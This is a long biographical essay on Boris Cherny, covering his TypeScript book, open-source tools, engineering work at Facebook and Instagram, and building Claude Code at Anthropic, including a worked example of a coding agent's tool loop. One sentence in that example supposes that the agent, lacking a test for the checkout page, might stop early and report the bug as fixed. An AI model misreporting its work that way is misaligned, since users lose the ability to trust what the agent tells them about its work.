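# Boris Cherny: from TypeScript author and Meta engineer to creator of Claude Code

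## Early jobs, open-source tools and the TypeScript book

Software engineer Boris Cherny created Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI model reads, writes and tests code for its user. In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he had not written any code by hand for about eight months. For most of his career he had written code for a living, and he had published free tools and a textbook for other programmers.

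### First jobs

Most of what is known about Cherny's youth comes from his own account. In The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast interview *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), he described learning to program for small practical gains. At about 13, he was selling Pokémon cards on eBay when he noticed that listings could contain HTML, the markup language of web pages. By adding blinking text, he could sell a 49-cent card for about 99 cents. At school, he stored the answers to maths tests in his graphing calculator. When the tests got harder, he wrote programs to solve the problems, and when those ran too slowly, he rewrote them in assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. He shared the solver with his classmates by cable, and the whole class got A's until the teacher told them to stop. To pay for an electric guitar, he built websites for strangers at 16.

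Cherny studied economics and dropped out to start companies. *Boris Cherny*, an unsigned notes page, puts him at the University of California, San Diego, between 2009 and 2011. The page is a weak source, but its dates fit the job he took next. In his interview with Ryan, *Boris Cherny (Creator of Claude Code) On How His Career Grew*, he says he was running his first startup at 18. It reviewed cannabis dispensaries, because he and his friends wanted free samples. The site caught on, and he got interested in the chemical testing of cannabis, which he says nobody was doing then.

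Around 2011 or 2012, after several more startups, he became the first hire at Agile Diagnosis, a medical software company in Palo Alto backed by the early-stage investor Y Combinator. The company wanted every American hospital to follow one Chicago hospital's protocol for cardiac symptoms, and Cherny wrote software that displayed the protocol as a decision tree in a web browser. Daily use stayed flat, so he spent a couple of days following doctors at UCSF, a San Francisco hospital that was piloting the software. They had perhaps five minutes between patients. Before they could sign in, they spent nearly all of that time walking to a computer, waiting three minutes for it to start and waiting another half minute for Internet Explorer 6. The team rewrote the product for Android, but doctors still ignored it. Cherny thinks doctors wanted to look authoritative in front of their residents, and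 using a phone undermined that. He left when the company turned to nurses and X-ray technicians instead.

AI Engineer's *Boris Cherny*, a conference biography, has the fullest list of his jobs. It lists him as founder of BC Design, co-founder of C4, and first engineering hire at ForwardMetrics and AgileMD, which is almost certainly Agile Diagnosis under another name. He later led frontend systems, the part of the software users see, at the advertising technology firm Turn, and then frontend architecture at the investment firm Coatue Management.

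Amobee's *Better Together* (2017), an engineering post about Turn's product, does not mention Cherny but gives an idea of the problems people in that job faced. One page of campaign data could have 200 rows and 48 columns, or 9,600 cells. Turn had used Angular, a framework that set a watcher on every cell and checked them all for changes. Turn's engineers moved the table to React, a JavaScript library for building pages from reusable components, and the time to draw 100 rows fell from about 20 seconds to 1.8.

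The biography gives no dates for these jobs; the first job it dates is at Facebook, which he joined in November 2017. The author's note in his *Programming TypeScript* (2019) lists his work in those earlier years as venture capital, ad tech and several startups, "most of which aren't around anymore".

### Thinking in types

Cherny didn't use to care about programming languages. Maybe ten years before he spoke to Ryan in December 2025, he crashed his motorcycle, broke both arms and couldn't code for a month. JavaScript, the web programming language he used at the time, took too much typing, so he looked for languages that needed fewer keystrokes. He started with CoffeeScript, a terser language that converts to JavaScript, and moved on to Haskell, a functional language in which programs consist mostly of functions that turn inputs into outputs without changing anything else.

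Later Rick, a colleague at the hedge fund where Cherny worked before Facebook, talked him into trying Scala, another language with strong support for this style. Cherny says he didn't understand it at first. The textbook *Functional Programming in Scala* is still the one technical book he recommends to everybody, and he told The Pragmatic Engineer that he had done all its exercises about three times. He took from it a habit he calls thinking in types.

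JavaScript variables can hold any kind of data, so a function that expects a number will accept text, and the mistake shows up only when that line runs, possibly while a customer is using the program. A static type is a label that states what kind of data a piece of code accepts or returns. For example, the type signature `total(price: number, quantity: number): number` describes a function that takes two numbers and returns another. A type checker reads these labels before the program runs and rejects a call like `total("ten", 3)`. Cherny believes that getting a function's type signature right matters more than the code inside the function.

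TypeScript adds such labels to JavaScript. Microsoft built it in the early 2010s under Anders Hejlsberg, who had earlier led the design of C#, and released it as open source in 2012, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. From JavaScript to TypeScript*.

A post on Cherny's blog, *React+TypeScript* (2019), shows what the habit looks like in practice. Take a button for a web page. It shows some text, and it either opens a link (`href`) or runs a function when someone clicks it (`onClick`). Programmers often describe its inputs like this, with a question mark for anything optional:

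```ts
type Props = {
  text: string
  href?: string
  onClick?: () => void
}
```

The description permits four buttons, and only two of them make sense. A button with neither input crashes when the page runs. A button with both becomes a link, because the code in the post looks for `href` first, and the click function silently never runs. Every further optional field doubles the count: three fields allow eight combinations, four allow sixteen. Cherny's fix is to list the legitimate buttons and nothing else:

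```ts
type Props =
  | { type: 'href'; href: string; text: string }
  | { type: 'onClick'; onClick(): void; text: string }
```

The vertical bar means "or", and programmers call this a tagged union. The `type` field is the tag, and with it the checker rejects a button with both inputs or neither before the program runs. TypeScript would otherwise accept a button with both, because the alternatives in a union can overlap unless something distinguishes them. Each new kind of button also adds one case instead of doubling the total.

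The drawback is that everyone who uses the button has to fill in an extra field. Cherny also warned that splitting a type up this way is sometimes impossible or needlessly wordy. The change protects only code that the type checker checks, so a caller writing plain JavaScript can still leave out both inputs, and the revised button no longer has the runtime error that would have caught the mistake.

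### Three open-source tools

Two of Cherny's open-source projects help get types into code that has none or has the wrong kind. His GitHub profile describes json-schema-to-typescript as a compiler from JSON Schema to TypeScript declarations. JSON Schema is a standard way of describing what data should look like, for instance that a customer record has a name and an age. A team that already keeps such a description can generate its types from it instead of updating both by hand. Some rules are lost in the conversion because TypeScript has no ordinary way to express them, such as a requirement that a number be no greater than 100. The types also disappear when the program runs, so incoming data still has to be checked separately.

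The other, flow-to-typescript, converts files to TypeScript from Flow, Facebook's rival type system for JavaScript. Its documentation labels it pre-alpha, as AI Engineer notes, and lists features of the two languages that have no exact equivalent, so a converted file may not keep every restriction in the original.

Undux, the third, had the most eventful history. It manages state, the data a page keeps while someone uses it, such as the text in a search box or the number of unread messages. When many components depend on the same state, React programmers often keep it in one shared store, and at the time they usually used Redux for this. To change a number, a Redux component sends out an "action", an object describing what happened, and a separate function called a reducer works out the new state from the old state and the action. Redux's *Prior Art* says that Dan Abramov, who created Redux,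 wanted completely predictable behaviour, and this indirect design lets programmers log, record and replay everything that happens in an application.

Cherny told Ryan that he just couldn't wrap his head around Redux. *Dead simple state management for React*, the documentation for Undux, describes two operations that replace Redux's procedure. A component calls `store.get('one')` to read a value and `store.set('one')` to get a function that changes it, and React redraws whatever depends on the store. Undux's design goals are total type safety, little boilerplate and familiar abstractions. Type safety means that a programmer who misspells a key or stores text where a number belongs gets an error before the program runs. Undux works with Redux's debugging tools, including the one for stepping back through earlier states. However, a Redux action can record that a customer emptied the basket,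 while Undux's built-in log records only which value changed, along with its old and new values.

Cherny says he wrote Undux while volunteering at a nonprofit, whose engineers adopted it, and that he brought it with him to Facebook. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the public repository to 26 October 2017, at most a few weeks before he changed jobs. Either the nonprofit's engineers adopted Undux within those weeks or the code is older than the repository.

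Facebook had an internal group where engineers asked for help with Redux, and Cherny found that they were asking the same questions he had asked. He posted about Undux, and a few people tried it. Then he wrote a script that collected the names of everyone reporting problems and counted them by team. He messaged each team's technical lead and manager to offer a talk just for that team. By his own estimate, he gave 20 to 40 of these talks in a few weeks, cycling across the campus between them. An early user on the notifications team spent late nights with him tracking down bugs that Undux had caused.

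Cherny says Undux was at some point the most popular state management framework at Facebook, though no published figure confirms this. Its following outside the company was modest. In April 2024 it had 1,496 GitHub stars, a rough count of the people who bookmark a project. Inside Facebook, Recoil and other newer tools soon replaced it. Cherny calls it "not that great of a product", though better than Redux, and recalls that it counted only as an extra in his performance review.

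### *Programming TypeScript*

Cherny's employer before Facebook used TypeScript, and he could find little good material on it. He told Ryan that he started a book because someone should write one. It took up a year of his life, and he wouldn't recommend the experience. O'Reilly published *Programming TypeScript* on 23 May 2019, a year and a half after he joined Facebook. On The Light Cone, Y Combinator's podcast, a host placed the book in the early 2010s and Cherny did not correct the date, but the publisher's 2019 date is the right one.

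Cherny admired TypeScript for how little programmers had to change to use it. He said on the podcast that its designers faced large bodies of untyped JavaScript, written by people who were never going to start programming like Java engineers, so they built types around the way those people already worked. This produced some odd features, such as literal types, which permit only a single value, like the tag `'href'` in the button above, and conditional types, which depend on whether another type meets a condition. Cherny says that even Haskell does not go this far. Haskell programmers could fairly object, since their main compiler has long had literals in types and functions that compute types, but few working web developers had met either idea before TypeScript.

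Cherny made the practical case for TypeScript in a Software Engineering Radio episode about the book. TypeScript is gradually typed, so a team can add checking to an existing project bit by bit while still shipping. It aims to catch common mistakes without burdening the programmer too much. It is also structurally typed, meaning the checker compares the shapes of two pieces of data and ignores their type names. This suits JavaScript, where programmers create objects on the spot. The weak point is TypeScript's escape hatches, which let programmers override the checker. They make gradual adoption bearable, but each one is a place where the old runtime errors can return. The episode covers when to use them and how to ban them.

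*Programming TypeScript* is a 322-page book for readers who already know JavaScript reasonably well. It starts with simple types, functions and classes, then moves on to a long chapter on advanced types, followed by web frameworks, servers and builds. Scala's influence shows in places. A section on type-driven development teaches readers to write signatures first and fill in the code afterwards. The chapter on errors compares four ways for a function to report failure. It can return an empty value, which loses the reason. It can throw an exception, which a TypeScript signature doesn't show, so callers forget to handle it. It can return the error as one of its possible results, and then the type checker makes the caller handle it. Or it can return an Option, a container from functional programming that holds either a value or nothing.

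Another chapter explains how a team can move old JavaScript to TypeScript in stages. The team first adds the compiler. It can then use the compiler to check the existing files and can annotate them in comments, though both are optional. Next, it renames the files one at a time, and it turns on the strict settings last.

There is little evidence of how readers received the book. O'Reilly Japan published a translation within a year, *プログラミングTypeScript* (2020), by Cherny, 今村 and 原. Cherny later found a copy in the bookshop of the small Japanese town where he was living. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that it was the coolest moment, and that he then realised he had forgotten TypeScript after a couple of years of writing only Python.

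He also founded the San Francisco TypeScript Meetup, which he was still running when the book appeared. He has called it the world's biggest TypeScript meetup at the time, though he gives no attendance figures. Through it he met programmers he had long looked up to, including Ryan Dahl, the creator of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. Meeting them persuaded him that "it's all just people, and anyone can do this stuff".

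## Engineer at Facebook and Instagram, 2017 to 2024

Cherny worked at Facebook, which was later renamed Meta, from November 2017 to August 2024, according to AI Engineer. TeamDay has him there from 2015 to 2023, but one of his first projects at the company launched in October 2018, which fits a 2017 start much better. The blurb for his interview with The Pragmatic Engineer says he spent five years at Meta as a principal engineer, but he reached that level only after moving to Instagram, late in his time at the company.

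Meta grades engineers who don't manage people on an "individual contributor" (IC) scale. IC4 is mid-level, IC5 senior, IC6 staff, IC7 senior staff and IC8 principal. Everyone's title was "software engineer", and colleagues learned each other's grades through rumour. In Cherny's experience, performance reviews depended most on scope, meaning the size of the problem an engineer took on, provided the engineer solved it.

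He joined at IC4 despite his years in startups and finance. He told Ryan that this was lucky, because a lower grade left him room to build things for their own sake. In his first week he pitched an idea to a vice president, who thought it was terrible. He took another to the team behind Messenger, the company's chat app. They turned it down but built it a couple of years later.

### Chats in Groups

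Cherny's first team worked on Facebook Groups, the pages where people gather around a shared interest or place, and he had a personal reason to like the job. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that he knew nobody else who programmed when he was growing up, and that he was embarrassed by the hobby until he came across a programming community on Reddit.

Cherny became a senior engineer through his work on Chats in Groups. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted to bring Messenger and Facebook closer together because people seemed to be moving from public posts to casual chats. The company had already tried two or three versions of this when a product manager named Steve suggested chats inside Facebook groups. Cherny started building it for the web, and when it showed promise, he asked for more people and got three engineers.

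Cherny's team had no user researcher, so at lunch he would go to the company cafeteria, show the people working there a new feature and ask them to open a chat. He prompted them as little as possible and watched where they got stuck. Only some of them found the chat. Soon the whole team was running these tests. Testing with a few people is enough to show that a button is hard to find, though not how popular a feature will be.

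Facebook released the feature in October 2018. Engadget (2018) reported that a chat could include up to 250 members and a call up to 50, and that members got notifications only if they opted in. According to the marketing site WeRSM, a member pressed "Start Chat" on the group's page, then named the chat and chose people in Messenger, and anyone else in the group could join an open chat. Cherny recalls being promoted to senior engineer at the end of that half-year. The other engineers on the project were each promoted one level in the next half-year.

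The chats lasted ten months. In August 2019 Facebook stopped allowing new ones and then froze the rest, saying its infrastructure could no longer support them. Social Media Today found this puzzling, since the chats ran on Messenger, which already served some 1.3 billion people, and guessed that spam was the real problem.

Cherny at least partly blames the organisation. The Facebook side had targets for daily users and engagement, so it shipped quickly and put up with bugs. The Messenger side had targets for reliability and speed, and its engineers were suspicious of newcomers whose features might worsen their numbers. He calls working between the two "a nightmare". Their lowest shared manager was someone like Chris Cox, one of the company's most senior executives, who was too far from the work to make the two sides cooperate. In hindsight, Cherny would have asked Zuckerberg to move Messenger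 into the Facebook organisation. In the same interview, he calls the product both the version that worked and a project that failed, though he adds that it later evolved into something successful.

### Latent demand

Cherny's most important principle in product design is what he calls latent demand. People use products in ways the designers didn't plan, and designers can learn what to build next by watching them. He also makes the stronger claim that nobody can get people to do something they don't already do, and that a company can only make it easier for them to do what they already intend.

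His standard example is Facebook Marketplace. By his account, 40% of the posts in Facebook Groups were about buying and selling, although nobody had designed Groups for commerce, so the company built a product for it. He says Facebook Dating had a similar origin, because about 60% of profile views were of people of the opposite sex who weren't the viewer's friends.

Marketplace launched a year before Cherny arrived, so he got the 40% figure second-hand. In a Lenny's Podcast interview transcribed by Versolexis, he dated the observation to 2016 and credited the story to Fiona, the founding manager of the Marketplace team. Deb Liu, who led the product, doesn't give that percentage in *The inside story of Facebook Marketplace*. She says work began in 2015, so an observation from 2016 can't have prompted it.

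Liu does confirm the pattern. She belonged to several mothers' groups whose members constantly sold each other used children's things. When her team let administrators mark a group as a place for trade, it found far more people in such groups than it had expected. Buyers struggled to find items scattered across groups, so the team gave Marketplace its own tab in the app. Sellers could tick a box to copy a listing from their group to the new tab, so it had items for sale before it had any buyers.

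However, Liu had pitched the idea in 2009, and several earlier attempts at commerce on Facebook failed. By 2012 she could see people trading in groups. She learned from this demand what to build, but the company took years more to build something that worked.

### Comet and the button that showed the wrong state

Cherny's next promotion came from a rewrite of the web version of Groups. He had his own reasons for wanting it, since he had written JavaScript for years before Facebook but was writing PHP, a server-side language, for Groups. The web version mattered because administrators preferred to work on a big screen with a keyboard. It consisted of static pages with bits of JavaScript added, and parts of a page could get out of sync.

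His managers resisted a rewrite, mainly because the company's infrastructure wasn't ready for one. Then another team began Comet, a project to rebuild the whole desktop site as a single-page app. Such an app loads once and redraws parts of the screen as needed, instead of fetching a new page each time. Cherny offered that team Facebook Groups as a test case without asking anyone. He then told his managers that Comet was coming anyway and that Groups could either do the work early or have to do it later.

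His managers told him he couldn't put 20 engineers on the migration. After several reviews he got 12, and he expected the job to take about a year. It took about two, and by the end 20 or 30 people were working on it, so his managers had been right to worry about how many engineers it would need. In December 2025 he guessed that five engineers using Claude Code could do the same migration in six months.

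Going first gave the Groups engineers a say in tools that later teams would use. The one Cherny remembers best fixed a bug in buttons that switch something on and off. Take a button that controls notifications. If the page waited for the server before redrawing the button, every press would feel slow. So the page redraws it immediately, on the assumption that the request will succeed, which programmers call an optimistic update. When the server's reply arrives, the page saves it in a local cache, its own copy of the data, and redraws the button to match. Now suppose someone presses the button twice in quick succession and the first reply gets held up on the way back:

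| Event | Button on screen | Setting on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first press | off | off |
| First press: the page sends "turn on" | on | on |
| Second press: the page sends "turn off" | off | off |
| The reply to the second press arrives: "off" | off | off |
| The reply to the first press arrives late: "on" | **on** | off |

An old reply could overwrite a newer one, leaving the button showing notifications as on after the user had turned them off. Cherny wrote a system that put the changes in a queue, so that the page sent the second request only after the reply to the first had come back.

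He says the queue traded reliability for consistency. A stalled request holds up every request behind it, and someone who closes the page too soon may lose a change that already appeared on the screen. He thought that was the right choice at the time, and he says everyone building on Comet ended up using the queue. He also wrote notes and gave talks to other teams on what quality should mean on the new site. He was promoted to IC6, staff engineer, for his work on the migration.

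### Who counts as a member

Zuckerberg wanted the Facebook app to be about communities, so he gave Groups a lot of engineers. Cherny estimates that the organisation had 150 or 200 people when he joined and 600 or 800 when he left for Instagram. Some weeks he wrote one plan after another, assigning 30 engineers to one project and 20 to another, with three technical options in each plan. He jokes that executives pick the middle option 80% of the time. He now thinks the company should have started with far fewer people and added more only as each product found its users.

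One plan was to merge the basic database structures behind Groups and Pages (the profiles that businesses and public figures run). The senior engineer in charge couldn't settle on a design. Cherny scheduled a three-hour contest for all the technical leads, split them into two teams, and gave each team a whiteboard and the same requirements. The two designs were about 80% the same. Work could start at once on the parts they shared, and the other 20% showed where the risks were.

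Another plan was to let people read any public group, and comment in some, without joining first. Cherny says it was a one-line change, but it had awkward consequences.

Cherny had a hard time convincing colleagues that open comments would fill up with spam, so he built a small Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a process many times with random inputs. Each simulated comment had some probability of being good or bad, and the display showed what happened to it. This helped win over the teams that dealt with abuse, and one of them ranked the comments so that fewer people would see the spam.

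The harder argument was about the database field that recorded group members. Previously, an administrator had to approve each new member, so membership meant that somebody had vouched for that person. Now anyone could join a public group by pressing what was effectively a follow button. Bob, the most senior engineer in the organisation and one of the first to work on Groups, felt strongly that these people were not members and that the database should store them separately.

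Cherny's team followed Bob's approach. Engineers changed hundreds of places in the code that used the member field to allow for the new distinction, which took six months or a year. In Cherny's view, they had only added an `if` statement in each place, without changing what the code did. He concluded that a single field could have covered both followers and members. Keeping two meant that everyone who built on Groups had to work out which to use.

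So Cherny reversed the decision and asked the engineer who had done the migration to undo it. That engineer knew the code best, and Cherny thought it was mature of them to agree. Undoing the migration also took a long time, but the work had at least made the team check every use of the field, so they knew the simpler design was safe.

Bob took the reversal well and supported Cherny's promotion to IC7, senior staff engineer. Cherny thinks it helped that he had carried out Bob's plan before arguing against it. The project had also made him uncomfortable because he was directing engineers of his own grade and felt like an impostor. He has since decided that a person's grade is a poor guide to what they will produce.

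### Automating code review

Cherny now spent more time directing others and less time programming, which he considers dangerous for an engineer because intuition about the code fades quickly. He still reviewed other people's pull requests, the changes they proposed to the shared code. Whenever he commented on a particular kind of problem, he tallied it in a spreadsheet with a link to the example. Once the same comment had come up more than a few times, he wrote a lint rule, an automatic check that flags a given pattern in code. He says these rules eventually automated most of his reviewing. Lint rules work for matters of style and known mistakes, but a person still has to judge whether a change is a good idea.

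He treated other recurring annoyances the same way. Groups had outages because nobody had tested the software on very large groups, such as one with 10 million members, and writing tests with that much data was tedious. Cherny noticed that profiles with huge followings broke in similar ways, and he persuaded an engineer to build a tool for testing both.

Cherny estimates that at one point 50 to 100 engineers were working on side projects he had thought up. Meta's performance reviews assessed "engineering excellence", which many engineers struggled to show, and working on one of his projects counted toward it.

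### Working from Nara

Cherny left Groups because he was moving to Nara, in a part of Japan he describes as rural. His girlfriend of about three months, now his wife, had found her dream job there. Meta's rules tied employees to particular offices and time zones. He tried to set up a Japanese office for Groups but failed, and a plan to join the virtual reality division fell through when his sponsor there left. Then Will Bailey, who ran a small Instagram team in Tokyo, asked him to help expand it. Cherny, who had never used Instagram, agreed and then installed it.

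Cherny remembers getting the job offer in about 2021. ExplainThis' *Before Building Claude Code, Boris Cherny Lived in Nara Making Miso* (2026) says he wrote his blog post *Learning to work (very) remotely* a year and a half after the move. The post is dated December 2023, so he probably moved in mid-2022.

Nara is 13 or 14 hours ahead of New York, so Cherny could attend few meetings with colleagues in America or Europe. Several important projects carried on without him. He admits in the post that this stung, because being in the meetings and hearing news early had made him feel important. He tried developing new products with the Tokyo engineers, but he was cut off from Instagram's product organisation in the United States. He also tried mentoring engineers in Singapore, whose working hours he could match, but he knew too little about what was going on in their office to be much help.

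In the years before, meetings and documents had crowded out coding, and he thinks he was starting to burn out. Now he was coding for more than 80% of the day, and he joked that he had become an intern again. According to ExplainThis, he was in the top 1% of Instagram's engineers by number of code changes. That count measures activity more than value, but he was working on problems that other engineers kept running into and had no time to fix.

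He also began handing over projects earlier. When one started to need a lot of coordination, he found engineers in the United States or in Europe, the Middle East and Africa to lead it and represent it publicly. He worried that he would lose the credit, but found that people still recognised his part. He spent the first hour of each day writing long replies that also answered likely follow-up questions, because a short exchange could take days across the time difference. He posted ideas where anyone could read them, and occasionally travelled to see people in person.

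Cherny liked Instagram's attention to craft, including a practice called unshipping, in which Instagram deleted features whose use fell below a set minimum. It did this because a feature that 10% of people use is clutter for the other 90%, and an app that only gains features ends up full of things the average person never touches. Deleting a feature upsets the few people who relied on it, and usage figures don't measure how badly they needed it.

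### From Python to Hack

Cherny had joined a team looking for Instagram's next big product, but he soon decided that he couldn't work effectively with Instagram's underlying software. Facebook's server code was in Hack, its statically typed offshoot of PHP, and ran on HHVM, a system the company had built to execute it fast. Instagram's was in Python. Cherny, who relied heavily on types, says that its type checker didn't work, and neither did the editor command that jumps from the use of a function to its definition.

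He argued that Instagram should move its server code into Facebook's main codebase, where the company's language specialists and best tools already were. He didn't think Python had been a mistake. He thinks Instagram's early rule, to do the simple thing that works, served it well as a small company. But he thought the rule had stopped working once Instagram had one or two thousand engineers and years of products built on top of each other. Many of his colleagues seem to have agreed, but the amount of work put them off.

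Cherny began with the people most likely to object, a group of infrastructure veterans who thought the move was a terrible idea and would never work. He visited them in New York with food and beer, and got to know them before raising the technical question. After that, other engineers who had wanted the change but had been afraid to say so came forward.

The project then grew until it needed a leader near the people doing the work, and Jake Bolam took over. Cherny follows a rule from *High Output Management*, by the former Intel chief executive Andy Grove, that you should delegate the work you enjoy and know well because you can tell whether it is going well. He says Bolam needed very little checking.

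In March 2026 he told The Pragmatic Engineer that the migration was still going on, as was a second one that was moving Instagram's apps from REST to GraphQL, a newer way of requesting data from its servers. He estimated that such projects take hundreds of engineers many years. He also said that a half-migrated codebase is a bad place to work because engineers must keep choosing between the old way and the new one. Instagram's engineers have worked under those conditions for years, and the benefits he promised depend on the work being finished.

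His work on Instagram's code led to a wider role, and by the time he left he was leading code quality across Meta, including Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp. Zuckerberg had told engineers to spend 20% of their time repairing old code, under a programme called Better Engineering. Cherny found that the programme had no goals or tracking, so he helped set up a central way to rank the repairs and tried to measure what they achieved. His team attributed a double-digit percentage of engineers' productivity to code quality, based on correlations it judged to be causal. He said on Lenny's Podcast that a year's work by hundreds of engineers might raise productivity by only a few percentage points.

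The Hack and GraphQL migrations contributed most to his last promotion, to principal engineer (IC8). Cherny remembers replying only "Cool" when Bailey, by then his manager, told him in a one-to-one meeting that he should go up for it. He hadn't asked for the promotion.

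## Joining Anthropic and building Claude Code, 2024 to 2025

Cherny first used ChatGPT while he was living in Nara. He told Ryan that he was the only engineer and the only English speaker in town, so he had nobody to talk to about technology and read the forum Hacker News every morning instead. ChatGPT amazed him. He now thinks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a kind of alien life form that people are bringing into existence. He decided he had to work on them and began talking to friends at the companies that built them.

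One of those companies was Anthropic. At his first lunch there, with co-founder Ben Mann and several others, Cherny mentioned an odd science fiction novel, which he recalls was by Greg Egan. He had never met anyone who had read it, but the people at the table knew it and started suggesting other books. Cherny says reading so much science fiction had shown him many ways AI could go badly. He wanted a job where he could help it go well, if only "in the tiniest way". He joined in September 2024.

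He admits he had only "sort of" taken safety seriously before then. At Meta, he says, people saw it as a tax. Integrity teams, which deal with abuse of the company's products, gave engineers work that nobody was excited about because it wasn't work on the product. The big worry there was election manipulation. At Anthropic he saw each model bring new risks, and he says they went "way up" with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because a model that could design viruses might threaten humanity's existence. Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it added safeguards as a precaution.

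Cherny also says that Anthropic has delayed releases until it knew the models were safe. He gives no examples, but the company finished an early version of Claude in 2022 and did not release it to the public until 2023.

### What Anthropic had already built

By the time Cherny arrived, Anthropic had been teaching models to program for three years. In July 2026 the company published a history of that work, *The Making of Claude Code*, which 凤凰网科技's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026) retells in Chinese. Dawn Drain, a researcher who joined in 2021, spent most of her first three years trying to make a model that could code as well as she could. She began with single small functions, which the model often got wrong. In 2022 Anthropic made an assistant for the code editor VS Code that suggested several answers to a question but couldn't search a project or run anything.

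Drain and her colleagues then gave the model a command line inside a container, a sealed-off environment where it could run code and see the output. In 2023 another team added file search and Bash, a common language for terminal commands. Drain also spent what she calls an embarrassingly long time teaching Claude to write diffs, which list the lines to delete from a file and the lines to add. Without diffs, a model has to rewrite a whole file to change one line.

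This research led to clide, an internal command-line tool. It was slow, and starting it took a string of commands that colleagues compared to a spell. When a folder was too big for one model to read, clide could answer a question about it by having a hundred copies of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, read parts of it at once. After Cherny wrote a pull request by hand, his colleague Adam Wolff told him he should have used clide. Cherny pasted in the description of the problem, and clide produced the whole pull request. The change was only five or ten lines long, but he had never seen a tool do that.

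Cherny joined Labs, a group Mann had started in January 2024 because he saw that nobody had yet built a coding agent that could do real work. Anthropic wanted a coding product of some kind. Cherny explained in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that the company thought one would help it train better coding models and study safety. It did not ask for a terminal program, as Cherny has often pointed out when calling Claude Code an accident. His first idea was a tool for checking code, similar to the lint rules he had written at Meta. Mann told him to try something bigger.

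### The prototype

Cherny had barely used Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs send text to Claude and get replies. To learn it, he spent about two days writing a small chat program that ran in the terminal, which saved him from having to design an app. He called it Claude CLI, where "CLI" stands for "command-line interface".

Then he gave it tools. According to Traces' *Summary* of his interview on The Light Cone, he copied a tool for running Bash commands from Anthropic's documentation, asked Claude to read a file, and then asked what music he was listening to. Claude wrote a short program to query his music player in AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications. Cherny didn't know AppleScript and wouldn't have thought of writing code to answer that question. In another version of the experiment, Claude took a screenshot of Apple Music and read the title from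 it. He also had Claude take screenshots of his video player and explain what was happening.

Cherny gave a different order of events in *Claude Code*, a May 2025 interview with Latent Space. In that account, the music and video experiments came first, and the program became useful only when he later gave it access to the terminal and the ability to code. In each version, he was playing with the model before he had a coding product in mind.

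Cherny posted a demonstration of the program on the company's Slack and got two or three reactions. The next day at the office, he saw a red and green diff on the screen of his colleague Robert Boyce, who was already using the program to write code. Cherny started working on it every night and weekend, and dreamed about it.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but it has charged a customer for delivery on an order of exactly $50. The programmer describes the problem in the terminal. Claude Code sends the description to the model with a list of available tools, such as searching the project, reading a file, editing a file and running a command. The model can only produce text. When that text is a request for a tool, Claude Code runs the tool on the programmer's computer, adds the result to the conversation and sends the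 whole conversation back to the model.

The model first requests a search for "delivery", which turns up a file called `delivery.ts`. It requests the contents and finds that the code waives the fee only when the total is greater than 50. So it requests an edit:

```diff
- if (total > 50) return 0
+ if (total >= 50) return 0
```

Claude Code shows the programmer the change and prompts for permission to make it. The model then requests a run of the project's tests, and one fails because the checkout page has its own copy of the rule and still adds the fee. The failure message names that file, so the model reads it, makes the same correction and runs the tests again, and they all pass. The loop ends when the model replies with a summary and no further tool request.

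The check is only as reliable as the tests. If nobody had written a test for the checkout page, the model might well have stopped after the first edit and reported the bug as fixed.

An autocomplete tool works on the line the programmer is typing. It could have suggested `>=` here only after the programmer had found the file and started to change the line, and it wouldn't have run the tests. In a 2025 talk, *Claude Code & the evolution of agentic coding*, Cherny described the change as a move from completing code to delegating work.

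Cherny told Platformer that "fancy autocomplete" was the best that models could do in 2024. That understates their ability, since clide had already written a complete, if short, pull request for him. Outside Anthropic, Cognition had announced its coding agent Devin in March 2024, and Aider was already editing code from the terminal. The biography accompanying Wolff's *Engineering at AI Speed*, a talk about the project, calls Claude Code the first terminal-based agentic coding tool. Aider arguably came first, depending on how much a tool must do unprompted to count as an agent.

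Because Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, a long job eventually exceeds what the model can take in. Cherny's team tried several ways of cutting the conversation down, such as shortening old messages and rewriting the results of earlier tool calls. They settled on asking Claude to summarise the conversation and continuing from the summary. They also considered elaborate ways for the program to remember things between sessions, but chose a text file, `CLAUDE.md`, in which programmers write whatever Claude should know about a project. Claude Code reads the file when it starts. Anthropic's rule for products is to do the simple thing first, which is nearly the same rule that Cherny thought Instagram had outgrown.

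### From two engineers to half the department

The program spread first to the people sitting near Cherny, then to their neighbours. In October 2024 he was working on it almost full-time, and every week he asked Raphael Lee, who ran engineering at Labs, for more engineers. Wolff, the team's first manager, wanted to keep it small because he expected a bigger team to spend its time on meetings and over-elaborate designs. Cherny now agrees that being short of people helped, because the team couldn't build anything complex and had to rely on Claude.

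The second engineer was Sid Bidasaria, who had never worked on programming tools before. According to *How Claude Code is built* (2025), he joined Anthropic in November and found the early version there, but 凤凰网科技 reports that he was at Labs from August, before Cherny. Mann also contributed a little. Bidasaria later built subagents, which let Claude pass part of a job to another instance of the model. FoxxeLabs' *The Accidental Revolution* reports that this took him three days and that he threw away the first two days' work.

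Anthropic released the tool to its own staff in November 2024. About 20% of its engineers used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth. Cherny remembers the chart of daily users going straight up. He recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that chief executive Dario Amodei asked him, "Hey, are you forcing engineers to use this?"

Those percentages count everyone who opened the tool, however little they did with it. Anthropic's staff also used it for free, and some used thousands of dollars' worth in a day. Cherny says he used it for perhaps 10% of his code during this period, because the model couldn't manage most tasks. Tristan Hume, who worked on making Anthropic's software run faster on specialised chips, found early versions of little help because his work required a lot of background knowledge, some of it about code with no public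 documentation.

Some people at Anthropic wanted to keep the tool private because, if it made the company's engineers faster, releasing it would make competitors faster too. The case for release was partly that Anthropic could make its models safer by learning how they behaved when people used them for real work, which it couldn't fully reproduce in a laboratory. Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November* gives the same reason for having products like this. The argument was convenient for a company that also needed revenue, but the tool was a reasonable test case because it let a model run commands on people's computers.

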